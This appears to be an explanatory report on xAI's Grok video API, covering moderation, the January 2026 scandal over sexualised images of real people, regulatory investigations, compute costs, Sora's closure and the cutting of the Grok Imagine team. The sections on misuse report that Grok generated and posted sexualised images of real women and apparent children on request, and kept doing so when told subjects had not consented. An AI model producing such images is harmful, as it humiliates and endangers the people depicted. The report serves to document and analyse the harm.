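Blocked clips should add very little to the cost for an advertiser whose clips rarely come close to breaking the content rules. If xAI blocks 10 of every 100 clips and the advertiser keeps one in five of the rest, the $56 bill buys 18 usable clips instead of 20, and each one costs $3.11 instead of $2.80. If xAI blocked half the clips, each usable clip would cost $5.60, double the price with no blocking, and a developer would do better to change the prompt than to keep retrying it.

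## Content rules and the misuse of Grok's image tools

When xAI opened the video API on 28 January 2026, Britain and the European Union were already investigating X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. Those images came from Grok's public account on X, and the published counts all end before the API opened. But a developer can similarly send the API a photo or video of a real person and describe how that person should look or move. Any business that offers the API to its own customers therefore depends on how well xAI blocks abuse.

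### What users could do on X

Grok has an account on X that replies publicly to users. Shortly before the scandal, xAI added an image-editing feature to it. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) described how users could alter online photos of real people with short written requests, such as one to remove a woman's clothes. Grok then posted the edited image publicly, where the woman could also see it.

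Software for faking nude photos already existed, but people had to seek it out. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok, by contrast, was built into a large social network, and using it took no technical skill.

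The requests began in late December 2025 and multiplied on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days.

xAI said nothing for days. News reports quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. A chatbot can write an apology or a denial depending on the request, so the text is no evidence of what xAI knew or planned to do.

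### The estimate of three million images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Times made a lower estimate.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
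|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | A random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, posted 1–7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of all images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

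The Center used AI to help classify its sample and found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then multiplied these counts by about 231 to cover everything Grok had posted on X, and estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

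Those totals are estimates from a sample of 20,000, and chance alone could make the larger one about 1% too high or too low. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could add to the error, especially since it is hard to judge someone's age from an altered picture.

The Center also used a broad definition, counting anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of an invented woman in swimwear could qualify, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims. The Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Its reporters also checked a selection of the images by hand.

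Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The Times reached a figure of the same order of magnitude using different data and software, which counts against any suspicion that the dispute biased the Center's figure.

A third group, AI Forensics, found much the same thing before the surge peaked. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covers more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. In 53% of the images, people wore very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share for children, but AI Forensics' count includes people in ordinary clothes and some 18-year-olds.

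X was slow to take the pictures down. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, or about 29 pictures, were still accessible on 15 January. If the sample was typical, nearly 7,000 such images were still online a week after X first restricted the tool. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct URL could still open it.

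### What X restricted, and what remained possible

X first responded in early January, when its Safety account warned users that they would face consequences for prompting Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok was producing such content anyway.

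On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. It also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered the Times' requests for comment.

The measures had a clear effect on X. When AI Forensics repeated its analysis on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. The first restriction can explain a fall in the number of images, but not obviously in the share, since paying users might ask for the same things. X had probably changed its filters as well.

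AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than its account on X. The Times confirmed that the January restrictions did not apply to either. Even on X, Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions therefore made it harder to humiliate people publicly on X, but people could still make sexual images in private and post them elsewhere.

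Reuters later found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, a finding repeated in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still available on Grok. The June report doesn't establish how the filters were working by then, because images generated earlier can stay online even after a company fixes its filters.

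Grok's small safety team may be part of the explanation. It had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents first reported by The Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### How moderation works in the API

xAI's developer documentation says that generated media is "subject to content policy review", but it doesn't list what the review blocks. It does explain what a developer's program receives.

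1. **The program submits the job.** It sends the prompt and any picture or footage, and gets a `request_id` in the usual way. Having an ID doesn't mean that the content has passed.
2. **xAI may refuse it.** The program then finds the status "failed" when it polls, with the code `invalid_argument` and a short message. xAI advises developers to correct the request or the input media before trying again.
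3. **xAI may filter the finished clip.** A completed job has the status "done" and a field called `respect_moderation`. If the field is true, the clip passed. If it is false, xAI's sample program reports that moderation filtered the video and doesn't print the link.

xAI does not say whether it runs separate checks on the prompt, the input and the clip. The advice about input media suggests that it can reject a photo, and the field in the third step suggests a check at the end. So does the rule, described earlier, that customers pay for clips blocked after generation. A final check is useful because the model invents so much. A harmless prompt about a crowded beach could still produce something that breaks the rules.

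Several of xAI's sample programs wait for the status "done" and then use the video link without checking `respect_moderation`. A developer who copies one of them may treat a filtered clip as a success. xAI's guide doesn't explain whether the reply still contains a working link in that case, so a customer might see either a broken player or a video that xAI meant to withhold. Checking the field before using the link takes one extra line of code and prevents both problems.

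A partner's app should keep a record of refusals, because xAI's API key identifies the partner's account, and the partner may be the only company that knows which customer typed a refused prompt.

#### Why filters also block harmless clips

Users of Grok's app have complained on Reddit that moderation became too strict and blocked innocent requests. These complaints are hard to assess because some come from people who wanted sexual content and others from people whose ordinary pictures the filter misclassified, and xAI has not published a rate of mistaken blocks.

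Content filters will inevitably make some mistakes because consent can't be determined from an image alone. A photo in a swimwear retailer's catalogue and an abusive picture of a stranger in a bikini can look almost the same. A filter can check for signs of abuse, such as a request to undress someone in an uploaded photo, but a cautious setting will also block the retailer's images.

Abuse is also rare on most business platforms, so even a good filter can block more harmless requests than abusive ones. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will stop 95 abusive requests and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests are therefore harmless, and five abusive ones still get through. Loosening the filter would block fewer harmless requests but allow more abuse.

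Developers whose products involve swimwear, medicine, dance or children's clothing have good reason to test the API with a few hundred ordinary requests before launch, because their share of blocked requests could be much higher than average. That share affects both the bill and the number of annoyed customers.

#### Differences between the app and the API

The restrictions that X announced in January applied to Grok's account on X but not to Grok's own app, so there is no reason to assume they covered the API. xAI promises business customers that it won't use their generated media for training, and advertises audited security controls and support for European data protection rules. These measures protect the customer's data but don't protect a stranger whose photo the customer uploads.

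The Center's and the Times' figures therefore can't be used as the API's error rate, and neither can the improvement that AI Forensics measured on X. To test the API fairly, researchers would have to send it the same requests, with the consent of everyone pictured, and count the refusals.

### Watermarks and provenance data

A visible watermark is the simplest way to show viewers where a fake video came from, but people can crop or blur it. Provenance data, a signed record inside the file that names the tool that made the video, is more informative but often disappears when a website re-encodes the video. An invisible watermark changes the picture slightly in a pattern that software can detect, and it usually survives more editing than provenance data.

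In early 2026, Google put an invisible watermark, SynthID, in Veo's videos. OpenAI attached provenance data to Sora's clips in the industry-standard C2PA format, and clips from the Sora app usually had a visible moving watermark too. xAI's guide to video generation mentions none of these methods, and its sample response for a finished clip has no field for them. xAI may still add a hidden mark, but developers can't rely on one that it hasn't documented. A business that needs its clips labelled should inspect a downloaded file and add its own label if necessary.

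Marks showing that Grok made the pictures would have helped little in January. Everyone could already see that, because Grok's account had posted them, and the women in them were humiliated anyway. Marks matter more for videos made through an API, which may pass through an app, a messaging group and a social network before their subjects find them. With a reliable mark, an investigator could at least work out which company to ask for records.

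### Who is responsible when a partner resells the model

If a man uses an editing app built on xAI's API to make a sexual video of a neighbour, British law gives different duties to the man who typed the request, the app's operator, which passed it on, and xAI, whose model produced the clip.

Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already an offence in Britain, even if the image was made with AI. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been unlawful to create such an image or ask for one. The law applies whether the user used Grok directly or through a partner company.

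Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users can share content with each other. If an app lets customers post clips in a public gallery, its operator has to assess the risk of illegal content, try to prevent it and remove it quickly. If customers can't share clips with each other, those duties generally don't apply to the clips, though the operator of a service that can produce pornography must check users' ages.

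Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot's private output to one person unless it is pornographic or comes from a web search. The same reasoning seems to exclude an API, which also returns its output to one customer. Data protection law applies more widely, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it in Britain, opened an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

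A contract between xAI and a partner can settle which of them pays if a victim sues, but it can't remove either company's legal duties. The partner also has commercial reasons to do its own checks, because it may lose access to the model if its customers keep breaking xAI's rules, and the victim will see the partner's name on the app.

### Investigations and outcomes to December 2026

Regulators moved quickly to open cases, but neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had penalised X over the images by their latest reported steps.

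#### Britain

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its new restrictions, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. It is mainly investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal images and acted to prevent and remove them.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, a flaw not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the flaw after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the investigation without ruling on it.

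Ofcom had still not reached a finding and planned another update before the end of the year. If it believes X broke the law, it must first publish a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a site.

#### The European Union

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, two days before the API launch. The main question in the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks before harm occurs.

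Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for Grok's account on X, where its pictures appeared in the same feed as everyone else's posts. It would be much harder to extend to a video that a developer makes through the API and never posts on X.

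The Commission had announced no outcome by 3 December. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, but in an earlier case unrelated to the images, over matters including blue checkmarks that regulators considered deceptive. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department.

French prosecutors have also been looking into the affair. By March they suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

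#### The United States and countries that blocked Grok

Several countries banned Grok in January. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, and both had restored access by early February. The bans put pressure on X while it was deciding how far to restrict the tool, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok for other things.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Two days later he demanded in a letter that the company stop creating and distributing the images. The federal government did less, and on 19 January Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted that Grok was still operating in the country with limited government intervention.

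The allegations in private lawsuits go further than those from regulators. Vergnolle describes unproven claims that xAI failed to build industry-standard safeguards and that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The second claim, if true, would be far more serious than a weak filter, because it concerns how xAI made the model and not only how people used it.

#### The ban on "nudification" tools

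An EU ban on AI tools that undress people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Digital Services Act deals with platforms where content spreads, whereas the AI Act deals with AI systems. A ban under the AI Act could therefore cover a generator that never publishes anything, a kind of service that Ofcom said it could not investigate under British law. This makes the ban more relevant to the video API than the Commission's case against X is.

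Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, given that the Commission had not finished enforcing the existing one after ten months. That complaint is fair for the images on X but less persuasive for private apps and APIs, which the older law barely covers. Regulators have yet to show how they will apply the ban to a general video generator. Unlike an app sold only for undressing people, it has customers who mostly want it for other purposes.

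## Partners, computing costs and staying in the market

xAI sells its video API directly and through other companies' platforms, so customers could find it in several places from the first day. Whether xAI would keep investing in it was less certain. Video generators run on the same scarce chips as coding tools and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave up Sora in 2026 to free computing power for other work, and in November xAI cut most of the team that had built Grok Imagine.

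### Who sells Grok's video models

xAI named fal and four other partners at launch. ComfyUI makes software in which users connect models into a workflow on screen. InVideo and HeyGen make video tools for businesses, and Flora offers creative teams a shared canvas. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, and OpenRouter added Grok's video models later.

Resellers such as fal and OpenRouter pass developers' requests on to xAI and handle the billing. HeyGen builds Grok Imagine into its own product.

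xAI gains customers it would otherwise have to find one at a time. The partner gets a video model without spending years and a fortune training one, and can replace it if a better one appears. That freedom is a risk for xAI, because a platform that lists thirty video models side by side makes all of them easy to leave.

Resellers also have to make money. Krea and EmpirioLabs add a markup, while fal charges the same as xAI. fal may get a discount from xAI, or it may accept a thin margin to attract developers who will also pay to use other models.

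The launch page includes a testimonial from each of the five partners, but these are weak evidence of quality. xAI chose which comments to print, and every partner makes money when people use the model. None gave a measurement or named a rival that Grok had beaten. Most also sell competing models, so their praise doesn't mean they would recommend Grok first.

The more specific comments are still useful. ComfyUI praised the model for retro anime and cyberpunk styles, which might give an anime studio a reason to test it. Flora called it a good fit for "early creative exploration", which is less demanding than producing a finished advertisement.

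### The money behind the launch

xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, the same month it opened the video API. It did not say how much of that would go to video.

SpaceX bought xAI in February, so its filing for a public share sale covers xAI's finances. According to the investor Tunguz's analysis of that filing, the AI segment had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025 and an operating margin of −199%, a loss of about $6.4 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. At that rate, xAI's $20 billion funding round would pay for about 19 months of building, before operating losses.

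The segment's revenue includes advertising on X and subscriptions, so the video API can only have been a small part of the business that investors were funding. This made it easy for xAI to sell video cheaply at first, and meant it could drop the product later without losing much income.

### Why video competes with coding tools

Chatbots, coding tools and video generators can all run on the same graphics chips (GPUs). A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between training new models and serving customers, and then among its products. The real cost of generating a video is therefore what the company could have earned by using the chips for something else in that time.

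Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation that takes these figures from a SpaceX filing. Another account puts the fee at about $800 million. At the higher fee, each GPU costs roughly $8,400 a month, or $11.50 an hour.

On OpenRouter, the January model produced 13.8 seconds of video per minute of waiting, or 828 seconds an hour. At the launch price of $0.07 a second, one uninterrupted series of jobs would bring in about $58 an hour. That equals the rent on five GPUs:

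`$58 ÷ $11.50 ≈ 5`

Video earns xAI more than renting the same GPUs to Google would, unless each job occupies more than five GPUs for the whole wait. xAI hasn't published how many GPUs a job uses, and several jobs may be able to share one. Part of each wait may also be time in a queue, in which case this comparison understates video's profitability.

But the calculation also makes video look more lucrative than it is, because it assumes that paying customers keep the chips busy all day and night. Demand for clips rises and falls, whereas Google pays a fixed amount each month. Most Grok Imagine users also use the app, where xAI doesn't charge per clip.

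### OpenAI closes Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that there was no exact timetable yet. OpenAI later published separate shutdown dates for the app and the API in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and it kept to both.

| | Sora app | Sora API |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 30 September 2025 | 6 October 2025 |
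| End announced | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 |
| Closed | 26 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Time from announcement to closure | 33 days | 184 days |

OpenAI's video API had been open for 169 days when the company announced its end, and the closing period lasted longer than that. Developers had little warning that they would have to move. On 12 March, twelve days before the announcement, OpenAI had added longer clips, 1080p output, video extensions and batch processing, according to TechInformed.

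#### The reasons OpenAI gave

Explaining the closure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he loved Sora but that OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to American Courant, a minor news site. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Sora's research team would keep working on world simulation to help robots with physical tasks.

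The second explanation fits OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), which had already described video models as a step towards AI that understands the physical world. Such research can continue without an app or an API, and it takes far fewer chips than making clips for the public.

#### The reasons others reported

Sora lost roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Its daily users reportedly peaked at around a million soon after the app's launch, then fell by more than half. If OpenAI was still losing $1 million a day after that decline, it was losing more than $2 a day per daily user. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included Sora, cost $20 a month.

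Altman's account is compatible with the reported losses, because a company short of chips will look first at cutting products that use many of them and earn little. But his account is more favorable to OpenAI because it leaves out the fall in users. The losses may also have mattered less than the chip shortage, since OpenAI was spending heavily on many products that lost money.

#### Disney

The closure also ended a partnership with Disney that was less than four months old. In December 2025, OpenAI and Disney had announced a three-year licence that would have let Sora users make videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney then pulled out of a related $1 billion investment deal, according to The AI Report's *OpenAI Discontinues Sora Consumer App and API, Citing Strategic Re-Focus*. Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit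 the video generation business". Altman said he had felt "terrible" telling Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro.

If a $1 billion investment wasn't enough to keep Sora open, no ordinary API customer could have saved it by spending more.

In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back. The article contrasted OpenAI's retreat from video with xAI and Google, which had "forged ahead", though that description of xAI was out of date within weeks.

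### xAI cuts the Grok Imagine team

In the first months of 2026, Musk treated video as a priority. On 11 February he reorganised xAI into four areas: Imagine, the Grok chatbot, coding and a project to build a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). The day after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, Musk wrote that xAI was "doubling down" and promised that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic", Bloomberg reported.

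Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, had already left in March, as had Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right first time around". The remaining team still followed through on Musk's promise of an upgrade, releasing version 1.5 in June and extending it in July.

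#### What is known about the layoffs

Around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine lost their jobs in early November, unnamed sources told The Information. Another report put the number at about 70. According to 钛媒体's Chinese news brief *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a few employees stayed to keep the product running while resources moved to coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. The brief also relies on unnamed sources and gives the figure of about 60, so it may be a retelling and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

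The best-attributed evidence is an internal memo by Mike Nicolls, the head of SpaceX's AI unit, which The New York Times described. Nicolls announced that the company was dissolving the 60-person team to align its structure and resources with its main priorities. At a staff meeting the same month, he repeatedly said that SpaceX was behind Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 凤凰网 reports both details in its account of the investigation.

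The memo leaves little doubt that the cuts happened, but it is less clear how many people remain. The Information wrote that the company had cut "most of" the team, whereas Nicolls seems to have dissolved all of it. Both would be true if the company broke up the team and moved its last few members to maintenance work elsewhere.

#### Renting chips to competitors

In May, SpaceX also began renting computing power in its data centres to other AI companies, and Anthropic became one of its largest customers. Anthropic's filings show agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) contrasted that figure with Musk's public attacks on Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

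To earn that much from the video API at the launch price, xAI would have to sell about 5.5 billion eight-second clips a month. That is more than four times the 1.245 billion clips people made in 30 days when most of them paid nothing per clip.

Rental income grew quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI revenue rose 247% to $2.56 billion, and $1.6 billion of it came from newly signed cloud agreements, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The rest of the segment, including Grok and X, brought in about $960 million, roughly 30% more than the segment's total a year earlier.

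Some reports exaggerate SpaceX's compute rental business. In *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, Udinmwen (2026) attributes more than half of the company's income to rentals. The New York Times had attributed that share to the whole AI unit, which also includes Grok, X and the coding company Cursor.

Musk was unhappy about the reason for the rentals. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to internal messages that The New York Times saw. He also warned that wasting GPUs could get people fired, and made some engineers justify their GPU use every week. SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, so it now had to show investors a profit. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said that renting out chips brought in far more than Grok did.

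However, the rentals don't fully explain the layoffs. In 2025 xAI was using less than half the capacity of Colossus, its first data centre, and Musk rejected suggestions to rent out the rest. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX later had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. At least some of the chips Anthropic uses were therefore ones xAI had struggled to use.

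Laying off engineers also frees the chips that the team would have used to train the next video model, not the ones that serve existing customers. This suggests that SpaceX was less concerned with the cost of generating clips for those customers than with whether another year of video research would be worth the expense.

Coding looked more promising to Musk. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, and Musk told its staff on the day the purchase closed that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Other projects besides Imagine also suffered. SpaceX closed its animated AI companions in September and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, an attempt to build an AI office worker, to Grok's main model and coding.

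#### Is xAI still in the market?

xAI kept selling the video API after the layoffs. It updated its guide to video generation on 13 November, the day the Chinese brief appeared, and that guide included the new lite model. Arena still ranked both the January model and version 1.5 on 1 December. xAI had announced no end date.

SpaceX also posted a new job in multimodal AI, meaning models that handle pictures, sound or video as well as text. The company may want to build video into its main Grok model, as Google has done with Gemini Omni. But one hire would not replace 60 people, and the job might not involve generating video, since multimodal work also includes tasks such as teaching Grok to read charts.

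For now, the evidence fits a product in maintenance. Developers can expect the current models to keep working for some time, but they have little reason to count on a version 2. A handful of people would have to fix any difficult problem, such as the limits of the editing model. SpaceX could find the chips for a new video model more easily than it could rebuild the team, because either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice after their first terms expire in early 2027.

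### The companies that stayed

Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou continued to release video models through 2026. Each of them already had an audience for video.

| Company | Video models | Where it can reach users | What supports the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Veo 3.1 Lite, Gemini Omni Flash | YouTube, the Gemini app and Google's cloud service | Mainly advertising, plus cloud customers |
| ByteDance | Seedance | TikTok and the video editor CapCut | Mainly advertising |
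| Kuaishou | Kling | Its own short-video app and Kling's website | Advertising and other income from the app, plus sales of Kling |

Google lowered its prices soon after OpenAI announced the end of Sora. It can afford to earn little from an API if the same model also helps people make videos for YouTube, where it sells advertising. But the chip shortage affects Google too, since it is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX.

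ByteDance has a similar advantage with CapCut, because people who open a video editor already want to make a video. X also gave xAI a large audience, but most of those people came to read and argue.

The clearest evidence that people will pay for AI video comes from Kuaishou, which reported that Kling's revenue passed $20 million in December 2025, or about $240 million a year at that pace. Kling 4.0 was still near the top of Arena's text-to-video ranking a year later. But SpaceX receives 46 times Kling's December revenue each month from Google's rent alone, so it could see a business of that size as a distraction, even though Kling matters a great deal to Kuaishou.

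Another option is to use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone with suitable hardware to run under the licence. Lightricks released LTX-2 this way in January 2026, and Alibaba has released earlier versions of Wan. No company can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded, but the customer has to rent or buy GPUs at the same high prices as everyone else. Quality may also be lower. Viewers rated the hosted LTX-2 Fast well below Grok.

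### Planning for a provider's exit

A company that chose Sora in early March 2026 had to replace it by late September. If it moved to Grok, news of the layoffs came less than two months after Sora's API closed. Changing providers is therefore a normal part of building on AI video, and developers can reduce the disruption by preparing early.

#### Notice

OpenAI gave API customers six months' notice and app users 33 days. Six months is enough for most teams to choose and test a new model, but 33 days is tight for a business that relies on the app and has a campaign under way. A large customer can ask xAI for a minimum notice period in its contract, but a small one probably can't negotiate and should assume it might get only a month.

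Buying through a reseller doesn't give customers more notice of a shutdown. When OpenAI turned off Sora's models, a platform that had been passing requests to OpenAI could no longer fill them.

#### Saving finished work

OpenAI told Sora users to download their videos as soon as possible. It hadn't decided whether to offer a final export after the closing dates, and would permanently delete everything once all deadlines had passed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

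Developers who store files with xAI should keep a second copy elsewhere, because its permanent links will stop working if xAI shuts down the storage service.

To continue a series of videos, a developer needs the earlier clips, the prompts, the settings, the exact model name and any reference pictures. Another company's model can use the same photo of a presenter, though it will draw the face a little differently. xAI's preset voices are harder to replace, so a company that has used the same voice in 50 advertisements may have to switch to a new one.

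#### The cost of switching

Changing the code is often the easy part, because most video APIs work similarly. A developer who keeps all the xAI-specific code in one place can replace it without touching the rest of the product. On a platform such as fal or OpenRouter, the change may be little more than a new model name and a few settings.

Testing takes longer because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose a company has 200 standard prompts and tries each one five times on a replacement that costs the same as Grok's January model. The 1,000 eight-second clips cost $560. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend a minute checking each clip adds $500, so the first round costs about $1,060. Rewriting the prompts that fail will probably take more staff time than checking the clips.

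Features can be the biggest obstacle to switching providers. A product that only turns text into short clips could use many other services, but fewer would suit one that relies on keyframes at exact times or on 14 reference pictures. Editing is the most vulnerable part of xAI's service because it still depends on the January model. If xAI retired that model without a successor, customers would have to go to another company for editing, even if everything else stayed online.

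A business that can't tolerate an interruption could continuously send a small share of its requests to a second provider. If 5% of its clips go to a model that costs twice as much, its total bill rises by 5%. The business would then already have working code, tested prompts and an account in good standing if it needed to switch.
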